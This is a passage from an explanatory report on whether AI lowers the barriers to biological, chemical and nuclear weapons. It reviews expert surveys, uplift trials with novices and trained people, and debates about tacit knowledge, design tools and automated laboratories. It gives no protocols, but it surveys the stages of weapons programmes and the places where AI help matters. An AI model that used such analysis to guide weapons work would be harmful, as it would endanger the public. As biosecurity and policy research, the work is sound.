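| Trained individual | The 2001 anthrax letters: five dead, if the FBI named the right man | Wish, then unsupervised access to a suitable laboratory |
| Novice | A few crude attempts, mostly with toxins, and no known mass-casualty weapon | Hands-on skill |

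## Which obstacles does AI lower, and which does it leave?

Before AI, the recurring obstacles to weapons proliferation were a lack of hands-on skill, laboratory access, organisation and, often, any wish to attack. How much AI changes depends on which of these obstacles it affects and at what stage of the work.

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), divides a weapons effort into five stages. These are research and development (working out what to make and how), acquisition (getting the source materials and equipment), production (making the material in quantity), weaponisation (turning the material into a usable weapon) and delivery (getting the weapon to a target). The stages need different skills, and failure at any one of them prevents an attack.

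An actor must complete every stage, so low chances at the other stages limit the value of help with any one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI doubles an actor's chance of completing research from 40% to 80%. If the actor has a 90% chance at each of the other four stages, its chance of completing all five rises from about 26% to 52%. If it has a 10% chance at each, the overall chance rises from 0.004% to 0.008%. AI doubles the overall chance in both cases, but only the first actor becomes much more dangerous.

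Bajema and Zarka spent a year asking experts where AI might help over the next five to ten years. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, paid for the study, but Bajema and Zarka's views are their own. They used a literature review and interviews to write a survey of about 150 questions, then discussed the findings at a workshop with people from government, universities and industry. Most core questions received 29 to 53 answers on biological weapons, 20 to 42 on nuclear and 17 to 34 on chemical. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries.

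The researchers deliberately favoured experts who advise or support governments, because there are hardly any real cases of AI in weapons programmes to study. The results are therefore informed opinion from a fairly small group, reported mostly in words such as "most" and "a majority" rather than in numbers. The overall verdict was that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser".

### Gathering scattered knowledge

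Much of what AI can accelerate is knowledge aggregation, or gathering public but scattered information. The steps are the same for a harmless project, such as four friends building their first wooden sailing boat. The information they need is spread over old manuals, timber catalogues, safety rules and decades of forum posts.

People new to woodworking have to find the right instructions, which is hard when they don't yet know the vocabulary. They have to reconcile conflicting advice. Two manuals may recommend planks of different thickness because one assumes oak and the other cedar, and it takes a while to discover this. They also have to adapt the instructions to the timber, tools and shed they have. Then something goes wrong in week six, and they need an answer to a question that no manual covers.

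A chatbot can help with all four steps, whereas a search engine mainly helps with finding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, describes much the same process for weapons, in which AI systems combine and interpret complex information already on the internet and tailor advice to what a user is doing. Users can also get help through video and audio while they work, so they no longer have to describe every problem in writing.

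The obvious weakness is that language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, and users need some knowledge of the field to notice. An experienced boatbuilder would spot a bad answer about planks, but the four friends might not notice until they were at sea. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley similarly argues that AI-generated laboratory instructions can contain critical errors that a non-expert would miss.

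Several of the experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers. This seems right for a lone beginner but too strong for a team. A competent chemist may need basic answers about electronics and be able to use them.

Aggregation also depends on the information having been written down. Research and production have large civilian counterparts in medicine and industry, which generate plenty of text and data. Weaponisation has few civilian uses. Bajema and Zarka point out that for biological weapons this leaves little relevant data for an AI model to learn from, and much of what governments know is secret. Models therefore tend to help less as the work moves away from ordinary science.

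### Planning the work

The four friends also need a plan. They must buy the timber first because it has to dry before they can cut it. Two of them can work on the hull while the others make the mast. The finished boat will be wider than the shed door.

Putting tasks in order, dividing work and spotting gaps require much less hands-on knowledge than doing the tasks, so they suit a language model well.

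Survey respondents put planning and operational support among AI's largest near-term effects for all three kinds of weapon. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, reaches a similar view about AI agents. These are models that plan, use software tools and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Agents might coordinate tasks and adapt a plan when circumstances change. The Forum thinks this could make an attack easier to carry out even if the underlying science stays just as hard.

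AI agents can already divide work among themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one arrangement in which a lead agent splits up a research question and gives the parts to other agents. Errors can then spread from one agent to the next, and agents fail more often as tasks get longer. That assessment rests largely on systems from 2025, so agents can very probably handle longer tasks now.

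A group may learn from a good plan that it needs somebody who can grow bacteria reliably, but it still has to find or train that person.

### What text cannot supply

Materials and equipment are the clearest example of an obstacle that AI lowers only in part. Bajema and Zarka's experts thought that AI could help less experienced groups work out what they need and who supplies it. The groups would still have to pay for it and take delivery, and governments control the most dangerous materials. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that export controls not only block purchases but also push covert programmes to buy from many sources. The parts may not work together, so staff have to do further research and experiments, which expose gaps in their knowledge.

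Manual skill is harder to see from outside. Ouagrham-Gormley's best example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at an institute in Russia designed it, and a plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, was supposed to produce it. The plant received detailed protocols and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment, conditions and expertise took three more years of experiments, and the result differed from the original. A chatbot probably would not have helped much, because the staff already had detailed written instructions, which are what a chatbot is best at producing.

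Testing takes time and physical work, no matter how good the software is. A simulation can rule out bad designs, but living organisms behave unpredictably and a process that works in a small vessel may fail in a large one, so a group that skips testing won't know whether it has a weapon.

Secrecy makes all of this harder because it stops people from talking about mistakes and disrupts their work. Ouagrham-Gormley notes that Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum all interrupted work, moved equipment or destroyed documents when they expected inspectors or police. AI might make secrecy slightly easier to maintain. Bajema and Zarka list smaller teams among the economic changes that AI and automation bring, and a smaller team has fewer people who might leak information.

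But a smaller team has less communal knowledge, which Ouagrham-Gormley says tends to disappear when a group splits up. An AI agent can assign tasks to team members, but it can't make them trust each other or stay for years.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that analysts overrate tacit knowledge as an obstacle. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses. From these cases, it identifies elements of success that language models can describe. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise expects AI tools to substitute for some knowledge that used to require decades of experience.

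The explosive is weak evidence about biology. It fits Danzig's explanation of why Aum did better with chemicals than with bacteria. The records of laboratory practice bear more directly on the dispute, as does one result in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, so evidently some of experts' unwritten knowledge can be written down.

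Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that such knowledge exists, but says it is only one kind of tacit knowledge. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the necessary skill is of that kind, which written tests can't settle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a real laboratory for this reason, and found that LLM assistance did not significantly increase how many completed the tasks.

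### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

The table simplifies Bajema and Zarka's findings. Each cell lists the help AI may give, then the main remaining obstacle.

| Stage | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Searching literature and proposing designs; experiments must confirm them | Predicting properties and proposing compounds; experiments must confirm them | Simulation and component design; key details are secret |
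| Acquisition | Identifying needs and suppliers; controls on dangerous materials | Identifying needs and suppliers; obtaining large quantities | Managing supply chains; fissile material |
| Production | Automation and process control; scaling up living systems | More efficient processes; handling toxic material safely | Making and maintaining components; processing fissile material |
| Weaponisation | Little; keeping organisms alive and effective | Some design help; hands-on expertise and experiment | Better simulation; experience of assembling complex systems |
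| Delivery | Planning; unpredictable conditions | Planning; unpredictable conditions | Guidance and targeting, mainly for states that already have weapons |

For biological weapons, AI helps most in the early stages. The study is less clear about production. Survey respondents saw AI and automation as a major uplift for scaling up, but the study's own list of trends describes this effect as limited. The two assessments may concern different actors, since the respondents were thinking particularly of well-resourced ones. Software can help a group run industrial equipment better only if the group has that equipment.

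The study forecasts only incremental gains from AI in chemical weapons, even though chemists can get more from written information. Existing methods already work well for many of the older agents, so there is little for AI to improve. The remaining obstacle is the dangerous work, which requires skilled chemists and suitable facilities.

Nuclear weapons are different because they need fissile material, which can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear explosion. In practice, this means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Mined uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope a weapon needs, and raising that share to weapons level takes an industrial enrichment plant. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor and then chemically separated from intensely radioactive fuel. Both routes require large facilities, specialised supplies and many trained people, and both are hard to hide.

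The basic science has been in open literature for decades, so a chatbot that explains it removes an obstacle that was never the main one. As Bajema and Zarka put it, AI cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium. A non-state group would have to steal fissile material or get it from a state. The study does suggest that AI could help such groups look for weak points in security, and this makes theft the nuclear risk to watch at the lower tiers. States that are new to nuclear weapons have more to gain in manufacturing than non-state groups do, and perhaps more than established powers, which have already refined their designs. (Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, don't need fissile material, and the study does not cover them.)

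Respondents were most confident about disinformation. They overwhelmingly agreed that generative AI could spread it about a biological attack, hamper the public-health response and add to the panic. Someone could do this around a small attack, or make up an attack, without getting through the five stages.

The study gives more than one answer about who gains most. In its list of trends, mid-level actors get the greatest uplift from AI in biological and chemical weapons. For biological weapons, the list names state programmes designing novel agents and scientists who lack weaponisation knowledge. Elsewhere in the study, interviewees say that capable states stand to gain most.

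### Chatbots and biological design tools

Part of this disagreement may come from people using "AI" for different kinds of software. Chatbots are general models trained mostly on text, and they can explain a method to someone who didn't know it. Biological design tools are trained on biological data, such as protein sequences and structures, and they predict or design molecules or sequences. They might suggest a protein that no one has made before, so they have more potential than chatbots to extend what even experts can do.

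*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) found no credible claims that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons. It assessed that AI mainly makes steps on existing routes easier. Scientists have since moved closer to designing whole organisms by using a biological model to generate a substantially new virus, though it infects bacteria and not people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that no published study has yet shown the whole process of designing a novel human pathogen with AI and validating it in the laboratory. It treats predicting a protein's structure, designing a protein, generating a genome and producing a living organism as separate achievements, and a dangerous organism would need further properties.

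Design tools are often easy to obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey that found high misuse potential in 23% of the highest-performing tools. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source. Chan and colleagues put the number of tools in that assessment at 57, so about 13 had high misuse potential, and eight of those were free for anyone to download. Using the tools well is harder. The user needs enough expertise to ask for a sensible design, and a laboratory to find out which designs work, because many fail in practice.

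Bajema and Zarka expect advanced states to build their own models on specialised data, while non-state groups and poorer states rely on public chatbots and commercial tools. Extending that division to the five tiers gives roughly the following.

| Tier | Chatbots | Biological design tools |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Can ask questions, but can't reliably check the answers | Little use without help |
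| Trained individual | Can check answers within one field | Can use some public tools, but has few ways to test designs |
| Mid-tier group | Can check answers across its members' fields | Can use public and commercial tools if a member has the right skills; limited testing |
| Well-resourced organisation | Can adapt models to its own needs | Can use tools and test the designs in its own facilities |
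| State programme | Can build or adapt models using secret data | Can build its own tools and test at scale |

AI agents could make these distinctions less clear by running the design tools for people who can't use them themselves. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested agents built on seven leading models. Many scored at or near 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when they had to choose a tool within a realistic biological scenario.

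The researchers then gave the agents simple tasks with two design tools. The agents could often operate the tools, but most could not do so consistently. Many failures came from mishandling data or from errors in working autonomously. Giving the agents more biological detail did not reliably improve the results, and Lee and colleagues infer that even someone with deep biological knowledge may find it hard to predict what information an agent needs. They also conclude that agents may help non-experts use such tools. However, operating a tool is still several steps away from having a working design.

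### Robots, remote laboratories and agents

Laboratory automation more directly challenges the argument from manual skill. If a robot does the work, manual skill matters less, and an AI agent may be able to write the robot's instructions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that included writing code for liquid-handling robots. Every agent did better than the median human expert. The agents were strongest where published knowledge and well-documented protocols existed, and weaker on a task that needed new reasoning.

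AI can also help with some laboratory work. Chan and colleagues report that code from an OpenAI model successfully directed a robot to assemble DNA in three validation experiments. They also describe BioMARS, which combines language models with a two-armed robot and can grow and maintain cell cultures about as well as people can by hand. In chemistry, earlier systems built on GPT-4 planned reactions and carried them out on automated equipment.

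These results weaken the general claim that AI can't help with physical work. They don't show that a beginner could get the same results, because specialists built the systems, chose the tasks and maintained the equipment. Bajema and Zarka's experts expected automation to reduce some barriers in biology, but they expected safety requirements and the variability of living things to limit its effect. People still have to notice when a robot makes mistakes, and the experts also thought automated equipment would require new practical skills.

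The need to own such equipment mostly favours well-resourced organisations and states. Cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and machines carry out the experiments, could extend access to much smaller groups. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update in the same series as the 2026 review, says that these laboratories can cut some experiments from months to hours, though people remain essential for oversight and implementation. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) notes that a customer can design an experiment in one country and have robots carry it out in another, which creates a legal complication.

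For a group with knowledge and a little money but no laboratory, such as the five-person cell described earlier, renting access to one might matter more than any advice from a chatbot. But the laboratory's owners can check who their customers are and what they want done, which is a problem for a group that depends on secrecy.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) identifies the distinctive danger as a single automated system that combines knowledge, planning, procurement and physical work. Such a system could do some of the work for which a lone actor would otherwise need colleagues. Laboratory demonstrations so far have covered parts of research, such as assembling DNA, growing cells and running chemical reactions. They have not included weaponisation, for which the VCDNP study found the least data and, in biology, the least help from AI.

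## Does AI turn novices into experts?

Before AI, the main thing novices lacked was hands-on skill, so a chatbot would have to substitute for that skill to make them much more dangerous. The most direct test is an uplift trial, in which researchers give one group access to AI and a similar group only the internet, then compare how well they do the same task. In some trials participants write answers, and in others they work in a laboratory. AI has helped novices much more clearly with the written answers.

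### Written tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Ten came from subjects such as English, philosophy and political science. They answered questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They usually did one long computing task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

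The novices in the AI group could use several leading models from mid-2025 and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, they were 4.16 times as accurate as those without AI. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, was 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. Experts working without AI also did four of the task sets, and the novices with AI outscored them on three.

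The ratio of 4.16 makes the novices sound more competent than they were. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the study, puts their accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Since 17% is only 3.4 times 5%, the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and questions. A gain of 12 percentage points is large, but novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong.

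Experts also scored low on one of the question sets, the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote to measure practical troubleshooting. It has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and novices with AI scored 28%. The questions are hard, and people get credit only if they pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. A novice who outscores an expert under these conditions may still be far less capable in a laboratory.

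The models did better on their own. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on the same test, according to Hindustan Times. They are newer than the ones the novices used, which explains part of the gap, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with the models in their own study. People who can't judge an answer may reject a good one, or ask a question that leads to a worse one. Refusals don't seem to explain the gap, since 89.6% of the participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

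A novice who had just copied the model's answers would often have scored higher. The 4.16 figure therefore depends on how well people used the models as well as on how good the models were, and it could rise as people get used to chatbots, even if the models stayed the same.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a trial closer to real misuse, in which novices drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using its Claude Opus 4 model scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues report that the uplift in Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to give the model a stricter safety designation, but they also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. In a similar trial with an earlier model, Anthropic found that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A plan's score doesn't translate easily into a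 chance of success, because one fatal error is enough to make an otherwise good plan fail.

### In the laboratory

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, three days to get common laboratory bacteria to make a harmless protein. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and five had only the internet.

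Three of the five participants with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI had made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the paper reports that four of the five with AI and three of the five without had finished, but its description of the attempts adds up to only two without. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the completion rates don't show what novices could do unaided.

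The researchers regard the study as a pilot, and their observations are more useful than the counts. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, and its instructions often mentioned a red button on machines that didn't have one. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to fix this, but some people found its answers so long that reading them slowed the experiment.

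*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a much larger trial of 153 people, which ran between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Half came from biological subjects, so many knew more biology than a typical novice. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 people had only the internet. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

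The five tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing the virus. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a final measurement. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

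| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers had chosen the last row as their main result before the trial began. By that measure, AI didn't help. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant, meaning chance could fairly easily have produced them.

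Cell culture came closest to showing a clear benefit from AI. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. This is one favourable result among several comparisons, so it deserves some caution, but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that made up the work. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, without helping them much to finish.

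Participants with AI sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

### What nine successes can rule out

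Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On this result alone, AI might have cut a novice's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubled them.

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Given how few people succeeded, the researchers calculated that their trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. If AI had raised the success rate to 12%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect almost two times in three.

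The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They did this after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than a planned analysis. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper figure matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence.) The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. For these participants and these AI models, a five-fold gain looks very unlikely, but a doubling is still possible.

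AI probably helps less in the laboratory than on written tasks, but the difference is smaller than the ratios of 1.42 and 4.16 suggest. Both studies used models of about the same age, so better technology can't explain the gap between the ratios. But ratios depend heavily on the starting point. In the internet group, 55% managed cell culture, and that rate can't quadruple. In percentage points, the gain in cell culture was about 14, slightly more than the 12 on the written tasks. The other laboratory tasks showed smaller changes, from a loss of two points to a gain of six.

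Experts had expected a much bigger effect. In a companion survey, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups, but the AI group by much more. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. He also values the trial for establishing what novices can do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

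The conditions were easier than real life in some ways. The participants had a laboratory and materials. Unlike an attacker, they didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project or hide their work. This is one reason the internet group's 6.6% is compatible with Righetti's earlier estimate that only about 1% of people with a science degree could make a virus.

In other ways the trial was harder. People could not study at home, ask anybody for help or continue after eight weeks, and they had only four hours of training in using AI. Righetti suspects trials like this may underestimate how much models can help someone who has months to learn to use them, or better tools built on top of them. He notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though he isn't sure uploading images would have helped. In the cell-culture results, people who uploaded more images did no better.

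The age of the models is a bigger problem. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the ones it tested are now more than a year behind. Righetti would like a trial about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and he thinks finding people who can run such trials is harder than finding the money.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters would associate a five-fold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. It seems reasonable that the danger would grow less than the uplift, since laboratory work is only one of the things an attacker needs.

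### Is tacit knowledge really the barrier?

Many people took the trial as confirmation that the need for tacit knowledge protects us from novices, a claim Brent and McKelvey had disputed two months earlier. They cited Anders Breivik, a Norwegian who was not a trained chemist but built a bomb that killed eight of the 77 people he killed in 2011.

Breivik is a single case, who succeeded without a chatbot, and nobody knows how many similar people tried and gave up. If determined amateurs can already teach themselves this kind of work, then novices are more capable than analysts thought, and the rarity of attacks has more to do with how few people want to carry one out. That would be a reason to worry about novices in general, but it wouldn't show that AI adds much to what they can do.

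For the second part of their argument, they questioned three models from 2024 about how to recover a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Yet in the 2025 trial, novices with newer models mostly failed at a simplified and harmless version of similar work. The users' expertise probably explains part of the difference. Brent is an experienced molecular biologist who knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. The trial's participants often couldn't do either, and Hindustan Times quotes Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

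The Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of experts, gives Brent and McKelvey better support. Its questions are about practical problems that people learn to solve through experience.

But answering a question about a failed experiment is different from running the experiment. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that getting genetic material into cells is far from enough to release a dangerous virus. The test is also easier than real laboratory work because whoever wrote each question has already noticed that something is wrong and decided which details matter. A novice in a laboratory may not notice the problem, and so will never ask about it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces 100 new tasks based on raw experimental data, describes a similar weakness in existing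 tests. Many use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work involves ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone else and then failing many times under supervision. Even pipetting, moving small amounts of liquid with a precise dropper, depends on the angle of the tip, the speed of the hand and the thickness of the liquid. Olvera writes that students sometimes try it more than 50 times before it works.

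The trial partly tests this. So few people passed the pipetting task at first that on the second day the researchers relaxed the rule for moving on to the next tasks. By the end, 78% of the internet group had passed the original test without a teacher or AI. The researchers were even more surprised that over half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which they had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge cells' health from a mentor. Olvera is right that these skills are hard at the beginning, but they don't seem hard enough to stop a persistent student with eight weeks and a good laboratory.

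Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio make this point more generally in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They object to using “tacit knowledge” for everything from holding a pipette to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before. They rank laboratory skills by how long a beginner takes to acquire them.

| Skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
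| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

These times are the judgement of SecureBio's scientists, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. The trial's results fit the top row well. Jia and colleagues also cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022, but this is weaker evidence because those students had teachers.

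The answer depends on how far down the table an attacker has to go. Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom are an obstacle for novices, but they think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Aum Shinrikyo's failure with bacteria and the three extra years of work at Stepnogorsk suggest that basic skills are not enough, at least for weapons made in quantity. But Jia and colleagues are writing about producing a pathogen, not turning it into a weapon, so both views could be correct, each about a different stage.

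### Wrong answers or unskilled hands?

If basic skills were within reach, something else must have stopped so many people at molecular cloning, where only 16% of the AI group succeeded. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out what it was.

Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and the right method for joining them. A language model ought to be good at this kind of desk work. The original analysis found that 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Since only 12 went on to succeed, it looked as if most had failed for lack of hands-on skill.

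The notebooks showed, however, that many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right pieces, and only 29 of those also used the right method. The twelve successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that bad advice from the models may explain part of the disappointing result.

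The 41% is probably too high as an estimate for everybody. The 29 people who got the desk work right may have been more careful or more able than the others, and so more likely to succeed in the laboratory. Counts from the AI group also can't show whether people with AI chose better or worse than people without it. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the popular reading of the trial, because many participants went wrong on explicit knowledge, which chatbots are supposed to be good at, before their manual skills had been tested much.

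This matters for forecasts because wrong advice is easier to fix than missing experience. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift. SecureBio has long warned about this risk, and some of its staff also worked on the written-task study, so a check by researchers with no stake in the argument would be useful.

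Newer models still make plenty of mistakes with practical work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 149 cases in which scientists had changed a published protocol to suit their own experiment, and asked nine models to make the changes. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Adapting a protocol is the fourth skill in SecureBio's table, which takes people months or years to learn. A model that does it moderately well could greatly help a scientist who can spot the errors, but a novice would have to act on the bad advice as well as the good.

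Automated laboratories could remove the need for hands-on skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the machines. But scientists built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals and stepped in when equipment failed, and the demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that the work doesn't show whether a novice could use such a system for anything dangerous.

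Repeating the 2025 trial with current models would help separate the two explanations. If wrong answers were the main problem, success at cloning should rise well above 16%, perhaps towards 41%. If success stays low even though people now get the right advice, critics of the tacit knowledge explanation will have to explain why.

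## How much does AI help people who already have training?

A trained person, such as a microbiologist with a doctorate, already has much of what the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial lacked. They know how to handle cells, what a normal result looks like and which mistakes are common.

AI could help trained people more than novices if it complements their skill, as a sewing machine is more useful to someone who can sew. It could help them less if it substitutes for skill they already have, as a satnav is least useful to a driver who knows the way.

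### Better questions, less to learn

Trained people ask AI better questions. A novice whose experiment fails may only be able to report that it failed, but a biologist can say what they measured and which causes they have ruled out. Trained people are also more likely to notice a wrong answer, and they have the basic technique to act on a right one.

Chan and colleagues expect the kind of benefit people get from AI to change with their expertise. People with some university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the replies. Experts in a neighbouring field can use AI to work in a field they don't know well. Experts in the field itself already have the basic competence, so they mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

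To illustrate how these effects combine, suppose a project has 20 steps and AI helps only with those a person would otherwise get wrong.

| | Steps right without AI | Steps wrong without AI | Share of those that AI helps them fix | Steps gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 18 | 10% | 1.8 |
| Trained individual | 10 | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Specialist | 18 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

The trained individual gains most here, because they have plenty left to learn and can use most of the answers. But this result depends directly on the percentages in the fourth column. If better models let novices fix 40% of their wrong steps, novices would gain 7.2 steps, more than anyone else. If the project needs all 20 steps, the specialist is still by far the closest to finishing, with 19.8, despite gaining no more than the novice.

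### Two tests from 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Everyone did five written tasks about different stages of creating a biological threat. Graders who didn't know which participants had used AI scored the answers out of 10.

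GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It also raised the completeness of the experts' answers by 0.82 points and the students' by 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. If the accuracy figures are right, the experts gained about three and a half times as much as the students, which would suggest that AI helps people more when they are already skilled.

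However, the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and lost time to its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, so the gap in training was narrower than the labels "student" and "expert" suggest. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 reached the level of experts without it, which favours the view that AI can substitute for training.

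RAND tested teams instead of individuals. According to Chan and colleagues, it found no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans written with a language model and those written without one. OpenAI's result was slightly more positive, which OpenAI says may be because RAND had fewer participants, used a different scoring method, set much longer tasks and didn't give its teams the research version of GPT-4.

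Both tests are now mainly of historical interest. In OpenAI's trial, GPT-4 had no web search or other tools. People took 20 to 30 minutes on each task and were no faster with AI than without it. In tests Anthropic published in April 2026, participants had up to 16 hours and a model that could search the web. The same model could also write a long laboratory protocol by itself.

### A protocol with 18 ways to fail

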